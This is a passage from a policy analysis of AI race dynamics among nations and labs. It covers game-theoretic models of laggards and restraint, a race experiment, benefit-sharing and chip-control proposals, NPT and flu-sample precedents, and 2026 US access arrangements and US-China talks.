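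The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, Argentina, Brazil and other countries known to be far behind in nuclear weapons decided that a race would be futile. The paper gives only one or two cases for each combination of secrecy and distance, so they show that the logic can hold but not how often it does.

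Still, the missile case suggests that a weak AI programme could do harm if its government exaggerated its progress. The exaggeration could frighten leading countries into hurrying, much as Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA win money from Congress. A programme known to be weak gives them no such reason to hurry.

The result that a new competitor can be harmless also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making the risk depend on the loser's precautions too. This makes the race more dangerous because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the loser is usually the less careful of the two.

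*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar concern, that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. If each project had an independent 1% chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one would be just over half. In practice the danger is much more concentrated, because only two of those countries have since produced more than a few frontier developers. But if dangerous abilities become cheap enough for trailing developers to acquire, the number of developers will matter more than the distance between them.

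### When a laggard gambles

In the models so far, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, studies a race over several periods. In each period, two states may learn more about a technology, and each decides whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states.

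A simplified version with invented numbers shows when a laggard would deploy early. Suppose a disaster does the laggard 1 unit of harm and losing does it e units, where e is higher the more hostile it is to its rival. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it deploys now, it has a 9% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of losing. Its expected harm is e if it waits and 0.11 + 0.80e if it deploys, so deploying is better for it when e is above 0.55. A sufficiently hostile laggard therefore deploys even though disaster is likelier than victory. If its chance of winning is only 1%, e must be above 0.92. A friendly laggard with e = 0.2 would need a chance of winning above 44%.

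The same forces operate in the full model, where a closer race can raise or lower the risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. When enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a fair chance of success, the laggard takes risks while still behind. The leader may then hurry too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

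In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful. The newer model differs because it rewards waiting. A state that holds back may learn to win safely, and a tied state has a better chance of being the one to do so.

Stafford and colleagues also look at races among more than two states. With three, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good. They suspect that additional racers raise the risk when the leading powers are level, because each is less likely to finish first if it waits.

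A safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back when the most powerful version has a slightly more than 17% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the chance is slightly below 17%, the laggard deploys too, and the total risk jumps.

China fits the description of a capable, frustrated laggard much better than any middle power. The draft uses Britain as its example of a state unlikely to cut corners to catch up with the United States. It also considers whether other countries could make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but it warns against reading the model that way and suggests that reducing hostility between the rivals may work better.

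### An experiment on falling behind

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company in a technology race.

In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and half that for one who had played Unsafe half the time. The setback hurt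 only the winner, just as an unsafe developer bears its own risk in the model that inspired the experiment, *To regulate or not* (2019).

The researchers registered two predictions in advance. Players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and a player's general taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups, a small to moderate effect.

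The 90% group's behaviour is odd. In a game of average length, nine rounds, two players would each expect 59 points if both always chose Safe and about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. People who still played Unsafe more than half the time were probably not weighing the risk very carefully.

The experiment's other findings were exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest pattern was that players copied risk-taking. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher after a rival had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

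The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe in a round, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead instead took slightly more risk. This is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe also puts players ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead.

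The experiment gives fair evidence that people match a rival's risks, but only slight evidence that those who are behind act recklessly. Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether having a rival, or having more of them, makes people less careful. Participants also played for a few pounds, with nobody else's safety at stake, so their situation was very different from a government's.

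### When the leaders would rather stop

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether companies could slow down without a government order.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm continues while the percentage increase in its future profits from another step exceeds the added risk of a disaster. For example, if another month of development would raise all future profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of ending them, the firm would continue. At a 4% risk, it would stop as long as its rival stopped too.

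If each of two firms can see at once when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms, so having more competitors does not by itself rule out restraint. But firms may race until disaster strikes if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. If they trust one another too little, racing to disaster is the only stable outcome.

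*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. In the model, danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Two firms that are level both do better by keeping pace with safety research when the risk of racing is above (1 − g) × (α − β). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. With invented values of 10% a year for α, 4% for β and 0.5 for g, the threshold is 3% a year.

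Racing can persist at higher risks than that, because one firm pausing doesn't stop its rival from advancing the frontier. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risks, and only restraint is stable at high risks. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a long time, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

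In the restrained outcome, the firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader waits for safety research or for its rival to catch up. The trailing firm's progress adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. A middle power could therefore keep building its own AI while the leaders paused, as long as it stayed well behind them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less optimistic about voluntary restraint. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses scientists in every field. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule on research speed would lengthen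 the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, but these results depend heavily on the scenario's figures.

Gan finds that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the excess speed. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would lead a lab to forgo a reduction of at most 0.75 points, so the desire to beat rivals must explain the rest. This result is partly built into the model, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest explains less of the gap in risk.

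In this model, adding labs gives each lab a stronger incentive to hurry if the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down a little as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. All the labs in the model are serious contenders for the prize, while hardly any national programmes are.

Five American AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and to audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe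 in the model only from 75% to about 54%.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumption that audits don't affect how much compute labs choose to use for research. A real audit would slow a lab down if it led the lab to delay a dangerous model. But a company that delays has no assurance that others will too, and in the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. All the signatories are American, so the accord gives no assurance about Chinese developers either.

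### When a new national programme would raise the risk

A programme that is visibly a year or more behind should have almost no effect on how careful the leaders are, and nearly all the programmes that governments have funded so far are that far behind. The best Chinese models are closer, and China is a more hostile rival to the United States than France or Japan is. By the earlier formula, a programme twice as far behind as China's would affect how careful an American leader is only if its enmity were more than twice as high.

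A programme near the frontier could make the leaders less careful. Ten middle powers might build one by pooling their money, as Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers because fewer teams usually means less risk, but a merger of trailing teams can also produce a stronger runner-up. The danger from a stronger runner-up would depend mainly on the enmity between it and the leaders. Democracies that trusted Washington to share the gains could come close to the frontier without causing alarm. After another cut-off like the one in June 2026, they might trust it less, and the same project would be more dangerous.

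Enmity also depends on what the loser gets, so some proposals would give the loser more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) proposes a commitment to share extreme profits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact in which a leader shares knowledge with a laggard that gives up a dangerous technology.

A public programme could lower the risk if it put safety ahead of speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that cautious public entry improves outcomes in some circumstances, but that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Chips are roughly a fixed pool while they are scarce, and a government that used its share to compete at the frontier would split that pool further.

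Programmes behind the frontier matter more during a long pause than a short one. If the leaders stopped, a programme one year behind would catch up in a year at their old pace, or in two years at half that pace. The leaders could ignore it during a six-month pause but not during a three-year one. For a long pause, each additional country with a serious programme would be another party that had to agree, accept inspection and be trusted. Extra competitors are therefore more likely to make a lasting agreement difficult than to speed up the present race.

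All these conclusions assume a fixed set of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model cannot choose to stay out, although most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. Other models have only two players. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) describes a race between the United States and China, and Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why those two are accelerating despite the danger. No model here includes a country deciding whether to build AI because someone else's AI has harmed it, so none can test whether exclusion produces new competitors.

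The models also leave out the losses of countries that do not compete. Suppose an accident would cause losses of 10 in each of two racing countries and 1 in each of 50 others. The total loss is 70, but each racer considers only its own 10. If the two cooperated perfectly, they would consider 20 and still accept far more risk than the world as a whole should. Gan's common rule has the same limitation, because it maximises only the labs' joint payoff. The models also omit smaller accidents such as the Medicare breach, since a disaster in them ruins the developer along with everybody else. OpenAI lost little from the breach, so fear of such accidents gives a developer much less reason to slow down than fear of a catastrophe does.

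## Does sharing or withholding AI help cooperation on safety?

Each additional country with a serious AI programme probably makes a lasting safety agreement harder to reach. Leading countries can limit the number of such programmes by sharing enough of AI's gains that other countries see little reason to build their own, or by withholding the chips and models needed to build them. The United States now does some of both, though mostly for reasons other than safety.

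### What the leaders could share

Benefit sharing means deliberately transferring AI resources, access or profits to countries that do not build frontier AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the research group GovAI, identifies three aims among supporters of benefit sharing. Some want poor countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to have more control over the technology they depend on. Governments of countries that lead in AI may want something in return, such as diplomatic support, new customers or compliance with safety standards.

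Only the last of these aims connects sharing with safety, and it could do so in two ways. A leading country could offer AI to any country that accepts common safety rules. The United States did something similar in the 1950s with its Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology. A leading country could also promise in advance to share the gains, so that others lose less if another country reaches powerful AI first. In the enmity models, a country that would do well even if it lost takes fewer risks to win.

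The effects depend on what the leaders share. Compute, data and training for engineers help a country build its own AI, which most directly addresses its complaint of being excluded. But they increase the number of AI developers, and Dennis and colleagues warn that more competitors at the frontier could push developers to skimp on safety testing. Each of these resources is also of little use alone, since a data centre without engineers stands idle.

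Access to finished models carries less risk of that kind, though criminals and hostile governments could misuse it. Price was an obstacle when Dennis and colleagues wrote. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. Sending a million tokens to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. AI companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Prices for a given quality of AI were already falling fast, so the market may remove most of the price barrier for ordinary uses without any policy.

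Money is the most flexible thing to share, because a government can spend it on AI or on clinics. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2019. A company promises, before it is rich, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Making the promise costs little, because the company will probably never have to pay.

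A company that promised half of its profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, would owe $150 billion if its profits reached $1.5 trillion. That is comparable to what rich countries give in foreign aid each year, but it is less than $20 for each person in the world. The money could do a great deal of good if it were concentrated on the poorest countries. But it would hardly persuade France or South Korea to cancel a national AI programme, and it would not help a hospital that lost access to its AI supplier this year.

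Such promises are also hard to keep. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, while it was still losing money. Governments often fall short too. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

A country that accepts safety rules in return for AI has to trust that its access will continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steady access is a benefit of 10 to a country, losing it suddenly would be a harm of 15, and following the rules is a burden of 4. If p is the chance that the supplier keeps its word, the deal is worth accepting when 10p − 15(1 − p) is greater than 4, so p must be above 0.76. After the June 2026 cut-off, few governments would easily believe that Washington is that likely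 to keep its word.

The supplier could instead hand over something it cannot take back, such as an open-weight model or chips on the recipient's soil. The country would then not need to trust the supplier, but the supplier could not enforce the rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier that withdraws access can leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never shared, and can use the threat of withdrawal to extract other concessions. They also warn that once powerful models are widely available, nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. Access that suppliers can withdraw is therefore safer for the world, but it gives a country less reason to give up its own programme.

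### Paying a laggard not to race

To avoid this problem, Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. No court enforces the pact, but the leader keeps sharing because the other country would otherwise start racing again.

Regular payments work less well than sharing knowledge, because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer has a reason to pay. With a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race remains believable. Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing pact can hold even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

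When winning is very valuable, though, the pact holds only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 5 through accidents and duplicated research. Under the pact, the leader is certain to win but gives the laggard knowledge worth 20, so the leader ends up with 80 and the laggard with 20.

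| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's result from racing | Laggard's result from racing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (small gap) | 55 | 35 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 20% (medium gap) | 75 | 15 | Both prefer the pact |
| 5% (large gap) | 90 | 0 | The leader refuses to share |

With these numbers, the pact works when the laggard's chance of winning is between 15% and 25%. More generally, if the pact transfers t and each side loses c by racing, the range runs from t − c to t + c. Fear of accidents widens this range, which makes a pact easier to reach. If each side lost 20 by racing, the leader would share even with a country that had no chance of winning, to stop it from causing accidents.

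The leader could offer less to a laggard that is further behind, but that laggard could do little if the leader broke its promise. A small offer also will not stop a country from doing research that is useful at home anyway.

This is discouraging for middle powers. Hardly any of them has a serious chance of winning the race, so leaders have little reason to reward them for staying out of it. Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets in 1958, only after it had made its own bombs. If AI leaders behave the same way, the pact gives a middle power a reason to start a frontier programme so that it has something to give up. Sharing could also backfire, as Dennis and colleagues warn, by turning a country that would have stayed out into a contender. The pact fits China better, though China may already be too close behind the United States to accept it.

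### Keeping the number of builders small

The case for withholding AI starts with the small number of companies that can make the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while the specialised goods needed for nuclear programmes each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Frontier training also costs so much that regulators need to watch only five to ten companies. Each additional country that can train frontier models gives thieves another place to steal them.

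Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It would work in this order:

1. A country passes laws on testing and securing frontier AI.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate (the IAEA), checks that the country meets common standards.
3. The members, including the five places that dominate the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that pass.
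4. A country that fails can try again once it has changed its rules.

Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Unlike today's American export controls, it would let any country qualify by adopting the safety rules. In principle this includes China, though Belfield expects the inspection agency to begin with American allies.

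Belfield considered chip smuggling relatively small, which looks too optimistic given how much of China's compute Epoch AI now attributes to smuggling. A treaty with more members might police smuggling better, but it would also give every country that failed the test a reason to smuggle.

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. No government has adopted it. Its main rules are:

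- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. By a simple calculation, 16 chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit.
- **Control.** The United States and China form the first executive council, and each has a veto. Other countries may join its discussions by invitation, and the council could later add members.
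- **Outsiders.** Countries that don't join get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

Members could keep using today's AI, and the drafters suggest attracting them with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The drafters keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. But they estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty depends on compliance from countries that have no vote.

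The main objection is that such rules would make exclusion permanent. Existing models would remain legal, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling what they had already trained, while countries that are behind could not catch up. South Korea's A.X K1 would probably break the limit, since training it took up to about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. South Korea paid for that model partly to reduce its dependence on the United States and China, the two countries that would run the treaty.

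Belfield accepts that critics could attack a chip agreement, as they attack the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, to resent it.

Whether this objection is decisive depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. A country that cannot win the race benefits from any limit that prevents a global disaster, even if the limit is unfair. Fairness still matters in practice, because a country that feels cheated will enforce the rules half-heartedly. Korea would lose much less from a limit on training if the treaty guaranteed that it could use the best existing models on its own soil, under terms that neither the United States nor China could change alone.

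### The nuclear bargain

The NPT came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Most of them promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons, but researchers disagree about whether its offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology reduced or increased the number that did.

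*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, had this effect. India, the standard example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, using heavy water from the United States. India never joined the NPT, so the treaty's inspections did not apply.

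The IAEA's own aid may have had a similar effect. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring. A nuclear power programme gives a country some of the skills to make a bomb, but it attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. Sanctions can also do more damage, because the country's electricity may depend on imported fuel and parts.

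These findings are less contradictory than they look, because Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow, studied outside help, while Miller studied whole power programmes, which many countries run with imported reactors and fuel. Some of the correlation with outside help may also exist because governments that already want a bomb ask for more help, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. A reasonable reading is that teaching a country sensitive techniques makes a weapon more likely, while selling it finished products gives it a supply it could lose by pursuing one.

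For AI, this favours sharing access to models that the supplier runs over sharing the means to train them. But misuse is easier to prevent with nuclear fuel than with AI. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5%, weapons need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model can find software weaknesses for both defenders and attackers, and suppliers' filters do not catch every misuse.

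The NPT also shows that an unequal treaty can last. The nuclear-armed countries have not disarmed, and in 2017 resentment over this led 122 countries to vote for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Most members, however, had no use for a bomb, so they gave up little by promising not to build one. Nearly every government has a use for advanced AI, so governments would want much more in return for restraint.

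### Indonesia's flu samples

Excluded countries can also withhold things that others need. Countries routinely send flu viruses to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies use the viruses to make vaccines. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had no claim on the vaccine, and in a pandemic rich countries would probably have bought most of the supply. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country that supplies viruses should get a share of what companies make from them.

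The refusal put everybody at risk, including Indonesians, because laboratories could not track how the virus was changing. It also worked, though it took four years of negotiation before the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Flu companies also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the cost of running the laboratory network.

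Companies owe these benefits under contracts they sign before a pandemic, so the arrangement depends less on goodwill than foreign aid does. The framework's main weakness is that it covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. It therefore gave poor countries no claim on Covid vaccines, and rich countries bought most of the early doses.

Indonesia had leverage because other countries needed its samples. Excluded countries could strike a similar bargain over AI only if they had something that AI developers or their governments want. The Netherlands has ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable. These countries could offer reports of accidents and attacks involving foreign AI, which would help developers find faults, but withholding the reports would hurt the countries more than the developers. For example, Australia gained nothing from the weeks when nobody knew about the Medicare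 breach.

The bird flu dispute also fits poorly with the claim that exclusion makes countries race. Indonesia talked to an American company about making vaccine locally, but it mainly demanded a share of other countries' vaccines, much as governments asked for access to Mythos in 2026.

### Who gets American AI, and what they promise

In 2026 foreign access to American AI depended on several separate arrangements, and none of them resembles the nuclear bargain.

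| Arrangement | Who gains access | What they promise on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations, from more than 15 countries | To meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Undecided: countries or companies | Nothing yet |
| Pax Silica | Members get a role in supply chains, but no guaranteed access to models | To secure supply chains, not to make AI safer |
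| American AI Exports Program | Foreign buyers of American chips, models and software | No safety rules in the launch announcement |

Glasswing comes closest to real sharing. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and around the start of June Anthropic announced about 150 more, including organisations in India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

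This way of choosing partners spreads the benefits widely. When a software company in Germany fixes a flaw, its users in Kenya are safer too, even if no Kenyan organisation belongs to the programme. But Kenya has no say in which software the partners check first, and a flaw in a system that only Kenyan ministries use may never get attention.

The partners' promises about the model's security make theft and misuse less likely, but they do not bind the partners' governments to any rule on AI. Partners can also lose access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to join. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the American order of 12 June then cut off cyber defenders from partner countries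 along with everybody else. On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted the controls, the European Commission was still hoping for talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using an OpenAI cyber model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit.

The G7 summit in Evian, France, took place from 15 to 17 June, during the cut-off. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates talked, mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a scheme to exempt a few "trusted partners" from the American ban. The partners could be countries or companies. They could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). The president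 of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told the summit that European use of the best models was also in America's interest, because the two financial systems are connected.

Safety played a small part in these talks. The G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to work with financial supervisors on the risks of frontier AI. At a lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Such an alliance could make access depend on common safety rules, which neither the "trusted partners" talks nor Glasswing does.

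The meaning of "trusted partners" narrowed nine days after the summit. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase, according to Fortune (2026), but the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 were American. On the same day, Mayer Brown notes, another developer released new models to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the American government. The White House's voluntary preview scheme also gives the American government access before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. Allies who had hoped at Evian to become trusted partners were therefore behind both the American government and American companies.

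Washington wants its allies to cooperate on chips and critical minerals through Pax Silica. The European governments that joined in June promised to do so without getting guaranteed access to models in return. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join the pact, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". He was describing a limited effort to fill gaps in American supply, not to build at the frontier.

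The American AI Exports Program offers more technology with fewer requirements in return. From April through June 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign partners. Its International Trade Administration lists economic strength, national security and closer ties with allies among the programme's purposes. Selling such packages could reduce exclusion from AI, and it would create few new frontier developers because buyers would run American systems, though they would remain as dependent as before.

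None of these arrangements offers AI in return for following safety rules, the exchange that Dennis and colleagues and Belfield describe. The Paris Call's signatories, by contrast, make promises about safety but get no access in return. For Europe, access and safety rules may even conflict. The White House rejects the EU's rules on AI, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that European legislation was not up for negotiation. If Washington made looser rules a condition of access, sharing would weaken safety regulation instead of spreading it. Nobody has reported such a demand about Mythos, but the US government already treats access as something that allies have to earn.

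### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The other way to reach agreement quickly is to leave most countries out. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account focused on keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that promise.

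The United States and China have good reasons to discuss AI safety without other countries. They have most of the world's AI compute, and each is the other's main reason to hurry. Two governments can also keep sensitive information secret more easily than twenty. An effective limit on their most dangerous work would benefit every other country, even those that hadn't signed anything.

But the two governments have little reason to raise problems that mainly affect others. An agreement between them could limit military AI and still leave Australia waiting months to hear about a breach, or let either government cut off a foreign hospital's AI without notice. Other countries might reasonably conclude that the two governments would look after only themselves, which would give those countries more reason to build their own AI.

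Opening the incident channel to any country that an accident affects would require very little of Washington and Beijing. It would have helped Australia in 2026 only if OpenAI had told the American government as soon as it discovered the Medicare breach in August. Companies would therefore need a legal duty to report incidents to their own governments. Washington could impose that duty without sharing chips or models.
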